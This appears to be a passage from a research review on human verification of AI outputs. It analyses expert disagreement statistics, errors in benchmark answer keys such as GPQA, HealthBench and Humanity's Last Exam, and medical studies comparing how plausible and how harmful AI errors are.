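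Experts may be better at interpreting what a search turns up, or they may just have more reason to search. A layperson who checks everything would search as often as an expert without any training, but wouldn't interpret the results as well. None of the comparisons between lay and expert raters separates these two advantages, because the raters had to judge every output.

Many people may not decide case by case whether to check a chatbot's answers, however. Yazan and colleagues found that the decision depended on the user's characteristics, with some people always checking and others never doing so. People who never check may still catch some distant errors, because they can reject an answer that seems absurd, but they won't catch a near-miss that seems plausible when they read it.

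Prompting people to check might therefore help more with near-misses than telling them to watch for anything odd. The evidence on prompts is inconsistent. In *Fakes of Varying Shades*, a warning helped people detect false answers without making them significantly more doubtful of true ones. In Liao and Sundar's experiment, a small warning icon alone didn't lower trust, which fell only among people who clicked a button to verify the answer. Where clicking was optional, the people who clicked may have been more doubtful to begin with. Kelley and colleagues found that respondents disliked general statements that AI makes mistakes but reacted well to advice to double-check, although some wanted to know how to do it.

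## Expert disagreement and the errors experts miss

Studies of lay verifiers usually rely on an expert to decide which outputs are wrong. If experts disagree or overlook errors themselves, the measured gap between experts and laypeople becomes harder to interpret. The problem is probably worst for near-misses. Two lawyers might well disagree about which of two housing statutes applies to a lease, but they would agree that fishing regulations don't apply.

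### Measuring agreement

Suppose two physicians each judge the same 100 AI answers and accept or reject every one.

| | B accepts | B rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A accepts | 80 | 8 | 88 |
| A rejects | 8 | 4 | 12 |
| Total | 88 | 12 | 100 |

They give the same verdict on 84 answers, so their percent agreement is 84%. That sounds high, but two people who each accepted 88% of answers at random would also agree most of the time. They would both accept 77.4% of answers (0.88 × 0.88) and both reject 1.4% (0.12 × 0.12), which makes 78.9% after rounding. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by comparing the observed agreement $P_o$ with the agreement expected by chance $P_e$:

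$$\kappa=\frac{P_o-P_e}{1-P_e}=\frac{0.84-0.789}{1-0.789}\approx 0.24$$

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. If each physician had accepted only half of the answers, the same 84% agreement would have given a kappa of 0.68.

Krippendorff's alpha starts from disagreement instead:

$$\alpha=1-\frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

Here $D_o$ is the observed disagreement, 16%, and $D_e$ is the disagreement expected if all 200 verdicts were shuffled and paired at random. With 176 acceptances and 24 rejections, $D_e$ is 2 × 176 × 24 / (200 × 199), or 21.2%, so alpha is about 0.25. Alpha is nearly the same as kappa here, but it also works with more than two raters and with missing ratings, and it can give large disagreements more weight than small ones. With squared distances on a five-point scale, two raters who are four points apart count 16 times as much as two who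 are one point apart. With this weighting, a near-miss counts as a minor disagreement, whatever its consequences.

None of these statistics shows which physician is right. If A's verdicts are the reference answers, there are 12 errors and B accepts eight of them, a miss rate of 67%. If B's verdicts are the reference, A's miss rate is also 67%. A layperson who missed 75% of the errors in this study would look careless but would do only slightly worse than a second physician.

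### Science questions that experts get wrong

GPQA is a widely used set of multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry that specialists wrote to be hard to answer even with a search engine. Rein and colleagues, who introduced the test, found that other experts in the relevant field chose the question writer's answer 65% of the time. Skilled non-experts with web access did so 34% of the time, and random guessing among the four options would give 25%.

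A gap of 31 percentage points is good evidence that searching the web does not replace expertise on such questions. But the experts still disagreed with the question's author 35% of the time. Their score rises to 74% after a discount for clear mistakes that they recognised afterwards. These mistakes account for about a quarter of the experts' wrong answers if the discount counts those answers as correct, or just over a third if it drops them. The rest could be gaps in their knowledge, flaws in the questions or real disagreements, and the scores alone don't show which.

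Many researchers use only GPQA Diamond, a subset of questions that both experts answered correctly and most non-experts answered wrongly. Selecting questions this way makes the reference answers more trustworthy. It also guarantees a gap between these experts and non-experts, so their Diamond scores can't measure how large the gap usually is.

GPQA measures whether people can find an answer, not whether they can reject a wrong one. A non-expert who couldn't derive the answer may still notice a contradiction in someone else's explanation, and an expert may accept a convincing explanation of an answer they wouldn't have chosen themselves.

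### Physicians who grade the same reply

HealthBench, a test from OpenAI, grades models' replies to health questions against written criteria, such as whether the reply tells someone to seek emergency care. To check the grading, physicians judged whether a given reply met a given criterion. Borgohain and Mariathas (2026), in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, analysed 60,896 of these judgements by 186 physicians. The judgements cover 29,511 cases, nearly all judged by exactly two physicians.

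The physicians split on 22.5% of the cases. They judged that the reply met the criterion 77% of the time, so they would agree about 65% of the time by chance (0.77² + 0.23²). By the formula above, their actual agreement of 77.5% gives a kappa of roughly 0.36. This is an approximation, because it pools criteria that are easy to meet with ones that are hard to meet.

Borgohain and Mariathas also quote a lower range for agreement between physicians, 55–75%, from the original HealthBench paper. This range probably reflects a different measure, since it is close to the F1 scores of 0.57–0.73 that they quote elsewhere. Those scores give the rarer "not met" verdicts as much weight as the "met" ones.

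Most of the variation in the physicians' verdicts (81.8%) depended on the particular case, and the researchers could explain very little of it. Differences between criteria accounted for 15.8%, and differences between physicians for only 2.4%. Removing the votes of seven outliers lowered the disagreement rate by just 0.06 percentage points, so a few unusually strict or lenient physicians did not cause the disagreement.

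The most useful clue to why physicians disagreed came from labels that other physicians had given to some of the health questions. Physicians split on 13.2% of cases when a question involved no uncertainty and on 13.4% when medicine itself has no settled answer. But they split on 28.0% when the question was ambiguous or left out information that the person could have supplied. Many of these disagreements may therefore be about what the patient meant or what else is wrong with them, rather than about medicine. Even so, the labels explained only about 3% of the variation in disagreement.

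Disagreement also seems to be more common near the boundary between two categories. In a study of breast biopsies that Borgohain and Mariathas cite, pathologists' concordance was 75% overall but only 48% for atypia, a category of abnormal cells between harmless tissue and cancer. In another, pathologists who saw the same atypia sample twice gave the same diagnosis only 53% of the time. A pathologist who gives two different diagnoses can't be right both times, and some apparent disagreement between experts reflects this inconsistency in individual experts' judgments.

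This is a serious problem for near-misses, which confuse neighbouring categories such as atypia and the diagnoses closest to it. A study that relied on one pathologist's diagnosis of each sample would record many near-miss errors that a colleague, or the same pathologist a year later, would not consider errors.

### Wrong answers in the answer key

Humanity's Last Exam is a set of 2,500 difficult questions from many academic subjects, written by nearly 1,000 contributors. The reviewers had graduate degrees, but according to *Humanity's Last Exam* (2025), the paper that introduced the test, they did not have to verify a solution that would take more than five minutes to check. The organisers later commissioned audits and offered rewards for finding errors.

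FutureHouse, which builds AI tools for searching scientific literature, used one of its tools and independent experts to check the 321 text-only chemistry and biology questions in Humanity's Last Exam. *About accuracy in Humanity's Last Exam* (Ríos, 2025) reports that published research directly contradicted about 30% of the official answers and supported about 50%. The other 20% depended on interpretation.

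One of FutureHouse's examples shows how close a wrong reference answer can be to the right one. A question asks how long a single-dose ampule remains usable after someone punctures it in a sterile environment, and the reference answer is one hour. FutureHouse and an independent expert read the relevant US standard as allowing one hour for a single-dose vial but requiring staff to use an ampule immediately. If they are right, the reference answer is a near-miss error, and a model that answered "immediately" would lose a point for a correct answer.

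The organisers' own estimates of expert disagreement are lower than FutureHouse's. The Center for AI Safety and Scale AI (2026), in *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities*, report 15.4% for the whole public set, based on a sample of 200 questions, and about 18% for biology, chemistry and health. The latter figure rises to 25%, fairly close to FutureHouse's result, if a single dissenting reviewer makes a question count as disputed. For the larger audit, the organisers recruited students from top US universities to solve the questions, so calling them experts is generous.

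Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *HLE-Verified*, went through all 2,500 questions and sorted them into three groups.

| Outcome | Questions | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Verified without changes | 668 | 27% |
| Revised and then verified | 1,143 | 46% |
| Still uncertain | 689 | 28% |

These figures don't mean that 73% of the official answers were wrong. Some revisions only repaired the notation or the explanation, and unresolved disagreement between experts was only one reason questions ended up in the uncertain group. Other reasons included a need for unusual assumptions or for specialists the team didn't have.

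The corrections raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 33% to 43% on the full set, and from 14% to 52% on the items where Zhai and colleagues had changed the question or the answer. Part of the rise might be circular, because the team compared the official answers with those of several frontier models when deciding which to trust. Experts made the final decisions, but if an expert shared a misconception with the models, the error could have stayed in the answer key or even been added to it.

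The high error rate results partly from how the organisers chose the questions. They kept only those that leading models failed, and a model "fails" a question with a wrong answer key whenever it gives the right answer. Suppose contributors submit 1,000 questions, 50 of which have wrong keys, and models correctly answer 80% of the 950 sound ones. The filter keeps 190 sound questions and nearly all of the 50 faulty ones, so the share with wrong keys rises from 5% to about 21%. Any study that selects difficult cases by looking for disagreement with official answers is likely to collect errors in those answers too.

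The organisers have announced HLE-Rolling, a regularly updated version. Another revised set, HLE-Diamond, has 1,000 questions, half on reasoning and half on knowledge. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* lists it as one of nine tests in the main index. The error rates above come from the older questions and may not apply to HLE-Diamond.

### When experts check an AI's work

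An expert who knows enough to correct an AI's error may still let it stand. For *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) ran a randomised experiment in which education experts reviewed student work that came with a deliberately wrong score. The researchers told some experts that a person had given the score and others that an AI had. They also varied whether the score was too harsh or too lenient, and measured how far each expert's revised mark was from an objective rating.

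When the score was too harsh, experts ended up 22% further from the objective rating if they believed the score came from an AI rather than a human. For example, a gap of one point after a "human" score would be 1.22 points after an "AI" score. When the score was too lenient, the label made no detectable difference.

Experts corrected harsh scores less fully when they thought an AI had produced them. Lack of expertise can't explain this effect, because the researchers assigned the AI label at random and the student work was identical. They attribute more than half of the effect to the experts' view that the AI was more capable and responsible. That explanation is less certain than the effect, since the experiment did not assign those views at random. The experiment also compared harsh errors with lenient ones, not small errors with large ones, so it doesn't show whether deference makes experts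 less likely to correct near-misses in particular.

Experts do not always defer to AI. *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) found that professional radiologists gave AI predictions too little weight, and that seeing the predictions did not improve their performance on average. A radiologist who distrusts the AI will accept fewer of its errors but also reject more of its correct findings.

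Physicians did badly in a small *Journal of Medical Internet Research* study of false research summaries. *ER Doctors Would Act on Fake AI Abstracts* (Yesil, 2026) summarises the results. Twenty physicians in emergency medicine and trauma surgery at four German hospitals each read four abstracts written by GPT-5. Half of the abstracts made accurate claims, and half made false claims with plausible explanations.

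| Abstract | Physician would act on it | Would not |
|---|---|---|
| True | 31 | 9 |
| False | 23 | 17 |

The physicians would have acted on 58% of the false abstracts and 78% of the true ones. They were only 1.35 times as likely to act on a true abstract as on a false one, and the 95% interval (0.98 to 1.85) includes a ratio of 1, meaning no difference. They also rated true and false abstracts similarly for accuracy.

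The study shows that these physicians could not reliably recognise false claims by reading them. It is weaker evidence that they failed to use what they knew. An abstract normally reports something new, so even a good specialist may have no way to reject a plausible result without looking up the paper. The physicians were also responding to a survey and might have checked the source before treating a patient. The study had no lay participants, so it can't show how much the physicians' training helped.

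DHInsights reports a comparison between doctors and laypeople, drawn from two separate experiments. In a study led by the psychologist Aranzazu Viñas, doctors judged a treatment moderately effective for patients whom an AI had classified as having low sensitivity to it, even after seeing evidence to the contrary. In one version, the same share of patients recovered with the treatment as without it. The doctors appeared no better than laypeople in an earlier study at noticing that the AI's classification was wrong. Noticing the error required comparing two recovery rates, which depends more on statistical skill than on medical knowledge.

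Most evidence on physicians who use AI at work doesn't measure missed errors. *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* (Hu, Guo and colleagues, 2025) covers 23 studies of AI-drafted replies to patients' messages. In several trials in US health systems, clinicians used only 12–20% of the drafts, at least at first. In one trial, clinicians sent 2.6% of drafts with few or no edits. A physician who ignores a draft hasn't necessarily found anything wrong with it, so these low rates aren't proof of careful oversight. In a study of invented messages from cancer patients, physicians' replies became more alike when the physicians worked from AI drafts, so a draft can influence the reply even when a physician edits it.

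### Why the reason for a miss matters

In these results, an expert counted as missing an error may lack the relevant knowledge, may have it but fail to apply it, or may disagree with the reference answer for good reasons. A miss rate does not separate these cases, though each affects the gap between experts and laypeople differently.

If a study's experts don't know the subject being tested, the study will understate how much expertise helps. The 12 raters in *EduPanel* who missed the mistake about meiosis had teaching experience, but not necessarily in biology. If the researchers had compared them with laypeople, they might have found no difference and concluded that expertise doesn't help people catch such errors. But a biologist would probably have noticed the mistake. Researchers can avoid this problem by using experts in the relevant subject or a source that settles the point.

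The measured gap also narrows when experts fail to apply what they know, but a closer match wouldn't help here. The experts who left harsh AI scores too low could evidently do better, since those who saw a "human" label did. Having experts write down their own judgement before seeing the AI's might recover some of this lost advantage. This would help laypeople less, because they have less knowledge to apply. Both situations could also help explain why models outperformed clinicians at finding flaws in medical exam answers, although disputed answers in the key probably contributed.

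Disagreement is more troublesome because it changes what counts as an error. Let $q$ be the share of recorded errors that are in fact acceptable answers, $m$ the checker's miss rate on real errors and $f$ the share of acceptable answers the checker rejects. The miss rate that the study reports is then

$$\text{measured miss rate}=(1-q)\,m+q\,(1-f)$$

Suppose laypeople miss 40% of real errors and experts miss 10%, whether the errors are near or distant, and both groups reject 10% of acceptable answers. Suppose also that nobody disputes the distant errors, but 20% of the answers recorded as near-misses are actually acceptable.

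| | Laypeople | Experts | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distant errors, measured | 40% | 10% | 30 points |
| Near-misses, measured | 50% | 26% | 24 points |

Faulty reference answers can make near-misses seem harder to catch than distant errors for both experts and non-experts, even when neither group finds them harder. They can also make expertise seem to help less with near-misses. A study could report these effects as an important finding about human oversight when the faulty answers are their only cause.

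The bias can also make the measured gap too large. If the expert raters trained in the same tradition as whoever wrote the reference answers, they may reject a legitimate alternative that laypeople accept. A treatment that is standard in one country but not in another could bias the gap in either direction, depending on where the raters come from.

### Separating errors from disagreements

A majority vote among experts is not enough to settle which recorded errors are real, because the majority can outvote the one specialist who knows the relevant paper, and two raters who disagree have no majority. Adjudication, in which experts examine the disputed cases and the reasons for each judgment, works better.

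The organisers of Humanity's Last Exam discussed each objection with the auditors and the question's author until they reached a consensus. In several cases, one reviewer knew of evidence that the others didn't, such as a decades-old paper, that confirmed the official answer. The fall from 25% to 18% in biology, chemistry and health suggests that more than a quarter of the questions with at least one dissenter were no longer in dispute after the other reviewers and the author had responded.

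Zhai and colleagues used a more elaborate procedure for flawed questions. Two teams of experts independently proposed corrections, and a third group then chose or combined them. When the evidence was inconclusive, they kept the question in the uncertain group and recorded why, along with the kind of specialist who might resolve it.

In a study of near-misses, at least two experts could answer each question before seeing the AI's answer or the key. If their answers differ, they would exchange reasons and sources. The error is real if an expert then says "I didn't know that," which shows missing knowledge, or "I should have seen that," which shows a failure to apply it. If both experts understand each other's arguments and still disagree, the researchers should record a disagreement and ask whether some missing detail would settle it, since HealthBench's physicians disagreed about twice as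 often when the question was incomplete.

Asking the same experts to judge some cases again a few weeks later would show how much of the disagreement comes from each expert's own inconsistency. Borgohain and Mariathas call for such a test because no physician in their data judged the same case twice.

Adjudication has its own weaknesses. Someone who wrote a question has a reason to defend it, and junior reviewers may give in to a senior colleague. Reviewers can also agree because they share a misconception, as happened with the raters who all accepted the error about meiosis. It helps if the final adjudicators don't know which answer came from the AI, since the experiment with student work shows that the label alone can change an expert's judgement.

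Researchers can limit this problem by reporting miss rates twice, once for all recorded errors and once for only those upheld in adjudication. In the invented example above, the second calculation would return the miss rates for near-misses to 40% and 10%, the same as for distant errors. If near-misses are still harder to catch once the disputed cases are excluded, expert disagreement is a much less likely explanation.

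## Studies that record both how errors look and what harm they do

The errors that readers find most believable may not be the ones that do the most damage. To find out, researchers need ratings of both plausibility and harm for the same errors. Most studies of AI errors collect only one of these ratings, and the few that come close to collecting both are nearly all medical.

### What a proper test needs

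Suppose a hospital wants to know whether its chatbot's most convincing errors are also its most dangerous. It could randomly sample the chatbot's answers to real questions and ask experts to find the wrong ones. Planted errors wouldn't work, because whoever plants them also decides how plausible and how harmful they are.

Lay readers would then rate how likely each answer is to be correct. They should see right and wrong answers mixed together without labels, because an error looks less convincing once someone has pointed it out. Experts who haven't seen these ratings would judge how much harm each error would cause if someone acted on it. If the same people gave both ratings, their opinion of an answer's danger would probably affect how plausible they found it.

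To learn about near-misses in particular, researchers would also have to record how close each error is to the right answer and sample the chatbot's output before anyone has reviewed or corrected it.

None of the studies reviewed here meets all of these conditions. One reason may be that such a study needs many errors. At the usual significance threshold, it needs about 85 errors to have an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.3, and about 194 for a correlation of 0.2. If a chatbot is wrong in 2% of its answers, experts would have to check about 9,700 answers to find 194 errors.

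### How checking can create a correlation

Sampling before review matters because checking can make plausibility and harm look related when they aren't. Take 100 errors, with 25 in each combination of high or low plausibility and high or low stakes. Half of the plausible errors are high-stakes, and so are half of the implausible ones, so the correlation is zero. Now suppose that checkers look carefully only at high-stakes answers and catch every error there that looks wrong. These errors survive:

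| | High stakes | Low stakes |
|---|---|---|
| Plausible | 25 | 25 |
| Implausible | 0 | 25 |

For a table like this, the correlation is the difference between the products of the two diagonals, divided by the square root of the product of the row and column totals:

$$\phi=\frac{25\times 25-25\times 0}{\sqrt{50\times 25\times 25\times 50}}=\frac{625}{1250}=0.5$$

An investigator who saw only the surviving errors would find that every high-stakes error was plausible, compared with half of the low-stakes ones. That is useful for designing a second check, but it doesn't mean that the chatbot produces more convincing errors when the stakes are higher, because half of the plausible errors are high-stakes, as before. Incident reports and malpractice claims are especially open to this bias, since they mostly concern errors that got past someone.

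Checking doesn't always have this effect. Suppose 80% of plausible and 40% of implausible errors survive when the stakes are low, and extra care halves both rates when the stakes are high. Then 20 plausible and 10 implausible errors survive at low stakes, and 10 and 5 at high stakes. The ratio is two to one in both cases, so the correlation stays at zero. The same holds whenever an error's chance of survival is the product of one factor that depends only on plausibility and another that depends only on the stakes.

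Real checking may be more like the first example, because extra care probably helps more with errors that look odd than with plausible ones.

### Specialists who rate medical answers

In *AI-assisted decision-making in mild traumatic brain injury*, Yigit, Kaynak and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4 to assess 17 published cases of minor head injury. Four emergency medicine specialists rated the answers on seven-point scales. They also found that five answers contained critical errors, meaning wrong recommendations or omissions that could lead to serious illness or death.

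| Average rating out of 7 | Answers with a critical error | Other answers |
|---|---|---|
| Ease of understanding | 6.05 | 6.47 |
| Scientific adequacy | 4.15 | 6.31 |
| Satisfaction | 4.00 | 6.31 |

These averages come from the paper's table. The text gives different figures, such as average ease-of-understanding scores of 5.1 and 5.6, but the pattern is the same.

The answers with critical errors were about as easy to understand as the rest, so a reader could not have used clarity to spot them. But there were only five such answers, and the study could easily have missed a real difference in clarity. The specialists found these answers less scientifically adequate, as expected, since they had also identified the errors. Because the study had no lay raters, it can't show whether a patient would have believed the answers.

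In one case, a small child could not move one arm after a short fall and gradually lost the ability to grasp objects. The child had a history of repeated nursemaid's elbow, a partial dislocation common in toddlers. GPT-4 discussed fractures, dislocations and nerve injuries but not stroke, the actual cause. Many parents would probably accept this answer, because an arm that stops working after a fall sounds like an arm injury.

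Izadi, Mosavari and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Education in Bariatric Surgery*, asked seven chatbots from late 2023 the same 40 common questions about a stomach-reducing operation, twice each. Surgeons marked 32 of the 560 answers as incorrect and gave 16 of those the lowest score, which meant "completely inaccurate, potentially harmful, or misleading".

The lowest score combines harm with inaccuracy, so it doesn't show that half of the errors were harmful. A completely wrong but harmless answer would also get the lowest score. An answer that was right except for one dangerous detail might count as "partially accurate" and not be among the 32. Many near-miss errors fit that description, so this scale is poorly suited to measuring their harm.

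The surgeons' example of a problem answer is numerically close to the truth. Google's Bard said patients could resume running and heavy lifting in the fourth week after surgery. The surgeons' own hospital requires patients to wait at least eight weeks, and guidelines advise against lifting more than 15 pounds in the first six weeks. But protocols elsewhere range from seven days to more than six months, so experts might disagree about whether this answer is an error.

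### Quality scores and harm

Other researchers have compared the overall quality of medical text with its potential for harm. If dangerous errors are hard to notice, text that contains them might still score well for quality.

Dennstädt, Schmerder and colleagues (2025), in *Comparative Evaluation of a Medical Large Language Model*, collected 50 questions that had come up in cancer radiotherapy departments. Three experts and a medical version of Llama 3 answered them, and physicians rated the answers without knowing their source. The model's answers scored 3.38 out of 5 for quality and the experts' answers 3.63. The physicians considered 16% of the model's answers and 13% of the experts' answers potentially harmful. Neither difference was statistically significant.

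Similar averages don't show whether the harmful answers were the ones that scored badly. Dennstädt and colleagues have published the individual ratings, so other researchers could check. They would still need lay readers, because a physician's quality rating doesn't measure how convincing a patient would find the answer.

In *Quality Evaluation of Large Language Model–Assisted Generation*, Zhu, Pan and colleagues (2026) seem to have found high quality scores alongside greater potential for harm. Senior physicians compared ward-round records for 256 patients with acute poisoning. They scored DeepSeek's records slightly higher on average than those of the patients' own physicians (24.14 vs. 23.86 out of 25). But they rated 3.1% of DeepSeek's records as having a high potential for harm, compared with 0.8% of the physicians' records.

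Those percentages represent eight and two high-harm records. Zhu and colleagues report a significant difference among DeepSeek, the physicians and ChatGPT, which had five such records ($p=0.02$), but a standard chi-squared test on these counts gives a p-value of about 0.16. They also report no significant difference in average harm, although their published averages and standard deviations imply that the models' records were clearly more harmful. The results may well reflect a real problem, but these inconsistencies make it hard to know how much weight to give them.

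*For the record* (O'Kane, Stonehouse-Smith and colleagues, 2026), a review of AI systems that write clinical notes, found that quality scores did not consistently match clinical safety. Notes tended to score better for organisation and readability than for accuracy. A well-organised note can therefore be unsafe, but these findings do not show that the best-looking notes are the most dangerous.

### Translations that patients can't check

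A patient who reads no English can't compare a translation with the original. The patient may notice a sentence that makes no sense, but can't tell from the translation alone that a sensible sentence has the wrong meaning.

*Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence vs Professionally Translated Discharge Instructions* (Martos, Fields and colleagues, 2025) compares translations by Microsoft's Azure AI Translator with professional ones. The researchers took 34 sets of instructions that a children's hospital in Seattle had given to families and divided them into 148 sections. Other translators scored both versions for fluency and severity of errors, without knowing which was which. An error counted as clinically impactful if it was likely to delay or impair care or harm the patient.

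| Language | AI sections with impactful errors | Professional sections with impactful errors | AI fluency (out of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 7% | 7% | 3.82 |
| Vietnamese | 41% | 14% | 3.01 |
| Chinese | 52% | 20% | 3.02 |
| Somali | 92% | 13% | 2.08 |

The fluency scores are some evidence of how the errors looked. The Somali translations were the least fluent and had the most harmful errors, while the Spanish translations were the most fluent and had the fewest. We would expect the opposite if the most harmful errors were the most convincing. A Somali-speaking parent would probably notice that something was wrong with the text.

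However, this comparison is between languages and shows little about individual errors. For instance, the most fluent sections of the Chinese translations might still contain the worst errors. The same translator also scored both fluency and severity, so one score could have influenced the other.

Awkward wording isn't a reliable warning either. The Spanish AI translations were less fluent than the professional ones (3.82 vs. 4.20) but had clinically impactful errors in the same number of sections.

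Individual examples show why it is risky to infer harm from how an error looks. One translation replaced "lethargy" with "excessive sleeping", a near-miss that the translators did not consider clinically impactful. Another told parents to expect "changes in poetry" after surgery instead of changes in sensation. The translators judged that this would impair care even though anyone would notice the mistake, since a parent who spots it still doesn't know the right word. They gave the worst rating to a translation that turned a feeding tube through the nose into a "test tube".

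Newer or more general tools may make fewer harmful errors. In *Assessment of Artificial Intelligence-based Translation Tools for Emergency Department Discharge Instructions*, Wu, Mackey and colleagues (2026) found that Google Translate and Microsoft Copilot each made five potentially harmful errors, while ChatGPT-4 made none. But they tested only four sets of instructions, in Albanian, Portuguese and Vietnamese, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

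### Physicians who can't read the translation

*Physician Detection of Clinical Harm in Machine Translation*, by Mehandru, Agrawal and colleagues (2023), comes closest to a proper test. They selected 28 sentences from real emergency department instructions and translated them into Chinese with Google Translate. Three bilingual physicians judged whether each translation was adequate and how much clinical risk it posed. Another 65 physicians then decided whether they would give each translation to a patient. These physicians were experts in medicine, but none knew Chinese, so they had no way to check the translations.

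The physicians first made these decisions without help. Then 35 of them saw a backtranslation, Google's translation of the Chinese back into English. The other 30 saw a label from software that estimates translation quality. The possible labels were that the meaning was consistent with the original, mostly preserved or only partly preserved.

The bilingual physicians had rated nine translations as posing at least a moderate risk. Mehandru and colleagues give detailed results for six of them.

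| Subject of the sentence | Clinical risk | Withheld after backtranslation | Withheld after quality label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fainting reflex | Moderate | 80% | 23% |
| Drinking fluids | Moderate | 89% | 40% |
| Painkiller that causes drowsiness | Moderate | 71% | 43% |
| Draining a knee | High | 91% | 37% |
| Two antibiotics | High | 94% | 53% |
| Epilepsy drugs | Life-threatening | 97% | 80% |

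With either kind of help, physicians tended to catch the more dangerous errors more often. After backtranslation, they missed moderate-risk errors 20% of the time on average, but missed the life-threatening error only 3% of the time. The miss rate should have risen with the risk if the most harmful errors were also the most convincing.

The life-threatening translation was badly garbled. It gave the diagnosis as "seizure of seizure" and turned a week of clonazepam, prescribed as a bridge between treatments, into "Clonazepam-am-bridge". The software gave it the lowest label. The translation was both dangerous and obviously wrong, probably because the system had failed to parse the original sentence.

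The two high-risk translations were harder to catch with the software, which labeled both as having kept most of their meaning. On average, more than half of the physicians who saw this label would have given the translations to a patient. The software also labeled two of the moderate-risk translations as fully consistent with the original. A convincing label can therefore hide a harmful error even when the reader has no opinion about the text.

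This pattern is weak evidence because it rests on only six examples, and the researchers chose the original sentences partly for their complexity and ambiguous words. The physicians could also read the English, so they knew that a sentence about epilepsy drugs mattered more than one about drinking fluids. They may have withheld the epilepsy translation out of caution rather than because it looked wrong. A separate rating of how plausible each translation looked would distinguish these two explanations.

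Backtranslation also seems to have made physicians more suspicious in general. Those who saw the quality label instead did better on adequate translations and on an overall score that took their confidence into account. The high detection rates after backtranslation were therefore partly due to physicians rejecting more translations, including adequate ones.

### Speech recognition notes before and after review

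*Analysis of Errors in Dictated Clinical Documents Assisted by Speech Recognition Software* (Zhou, Blackley and colleagues, 2018) provides stronger evidence that people can catch harmful errors. The researchers compared three versions of 217 notes physicians had dictated. Software produced the first version, a professional transcriptionist corrected it, and the physician then reviewed and signed the corrected version. The researchers counted an error as clinically significant if it could plausibly change how someone interpreted the note and so affect the patient's care.

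The share of notes with at least one such error fell from 63.6% to 14.7% after the transcriptionist's corrections and to 7.8% after the physician's review. The number of individual errors fell even further. The first two rows of this table also include nonsense errors and deletions.

| Errors | Software | After transcriptionist | Signed note |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinically significant | 468 | 41 | 21 |
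| Not clinically significant | 7,693 | 420 | 307 |
| Nonsense | 574 | 31 | 12 |
| Deletions | 2,829 | 174 | 133 |

The two reviews together reduced clinically significant errors by 95.5% and other errors by 96.0%, so clinically significant errors were about as likely to remain as the others.

The two stages had different effects, though. After the transcriptionists' work, 8.8% of the clinically significant errors remained, compared with 5.5% of the others. The physicians then cut the remaining significant errors by about half and the others by only 27%, probably because they knew which details mattered and left some harmless mistakes alone. Checking that depends on the stakes in this way can distort the relationship between plausibility and harm among the errors that remain.

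How an error looked also seems to have mattered. The signed notes contained 2.1% as many nonsense errors as the software's version, and 4.7% as many deletions. A typical nonsense error changed "follow up in 3 to 5 d" to "neck veins are evaluated", which is hard to overlook. All of these percentages are approximate, because transcriptionists and physicians may have introduced some of the final errors themselves.

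These reviewers could find out what the notes were meant to say, unlike most people who check a chatbot's answer. Transcriptionists can normally listen to the recording, and the physicians had dictated the notes.

Some dangerous errors still got through. One physician prescribed the opioid oxycodone every four hours as needed for pain. The software dropped the abbreviation for "as needed", and neither reviewer restored it. The signed note contained an ordinary-looking prescription for regular doses.

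### Omissions as a rival explanation

The oxycodone error was dangerous and easy to miss because it was an omission. An answer can leave out the one instruction that matters even when every sentence in it is correct. If harmful errors often look convincing, omissions may be the reason, and near-misses may have little to do with it.

Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025), in *First, do NOHARM*, provide the most detailed evidence of how much harm omissions could do. They created 100 cases based on physicians' real requests for specialist advice, along with 1,000 variants. Specialists and other physicians rated 4,249 possible actions, such as ordering a test or starting a drug, for how much good or harm each would do. The researchers then compared the advice of 20 language models and four clinical AI tools with these ratings.

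Following a system's advice directly could have caused severe harm in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases, depending on the system. Omissions accounted for more than 80% of the severe errors. Wu and colleagues argue that an incomplete answer from a trusted system looks the same as a complete one. That is plausible, but they didn't ask readers to rate how complete or convincing the answers seemed.

The 80% figure is probably too high. The automatic grader often counted an action as omitted when the answer implied it but didn't state it. Many omissions also concerned counselling and follow-up, which may be outside the usual scope of a model's or physician's answer to such a request. But these problems would have to be very large to change the conclusion that omissions are more common than harmful recommendations. If 80 of 100 severe errors are counted as omissions, 60 of those would have to be spurious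 for the two to be equally common.

The meaning of "harm" also differs between omissions and near-misses. Doing nothing had the potential for severe harm in 37% of cases, a higher share than for any model's advice. An omission is harmful compared with complete advice but may leave the patient no worse off than without the AI, whereas a wrong drug can leave the patient worse off than no advice would have. Researchers who compare the two need to measure harm against the same baseline.

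*IatroBench* (2026) also reports more harm from omissions than from what models said or recommended. Across six models, average omission harm scores ranged from 0.79 to 2.28, while no model scored above 0.61 for harm from what it said or recommended. A version of Anthropic's Opus assigned these scores, and Opus was also among the models tested, so the exact scores warrant some caution.

Individual omissions may be less serious than other errors even if they do more harm in total. In the clinical notes that Asgari and colleagues studied, doctors classified 84 of 191 hallucinated sentences (44%) as major, compared with only 286 of 1,712 omissions (17%). But omissions were so much more common that major omissions outnumbered major hallucinations by more than three to one. This is why the formula for remaining harm separates the number of errors from the average harm per error.

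These notes could support a much better test. The errors came from the model itself, and doctors identified them before anyone had corrected the notes. The 191 hallucinated sentences are nearly enough to detect a correlation of 0.2, although the effective sample would be smaller because all 450 notes came from the same 25 consultations. The notes still lack plausibility ratings from readers who haven't seen the consultation transcript.

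Rating the severity of each error would be more informative than dividing errors into major and minor. *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries* reports that individual errors in summaries of 100 visits had a low potential for harm on average. But a few of those errors could still be very dangerous, and the correlation between harm and plausibility could depend mostly on those few.

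It isn't clear that AI systems omit more than people do. Zhu and colleagues found an average of 1.62 omissions in DeepSeek's records and 0.68 in the physicians'. But *For the record* describes a direct comparison in which AI omitted less than clinicians and added more unsupported detail.

People can also introduce omissions when they use good advice. In the NOHARM study, 101 physicians wrote plans for some of the cases, with or without AI help. Those with AI help did better, but they often left out valuable recommendations from the AI. Including all of these would have made their plans score higher than both what they actually wrote and the AI's own plans. A harmful gap in the final plan may therefore come from the physician who reviewed the advice.

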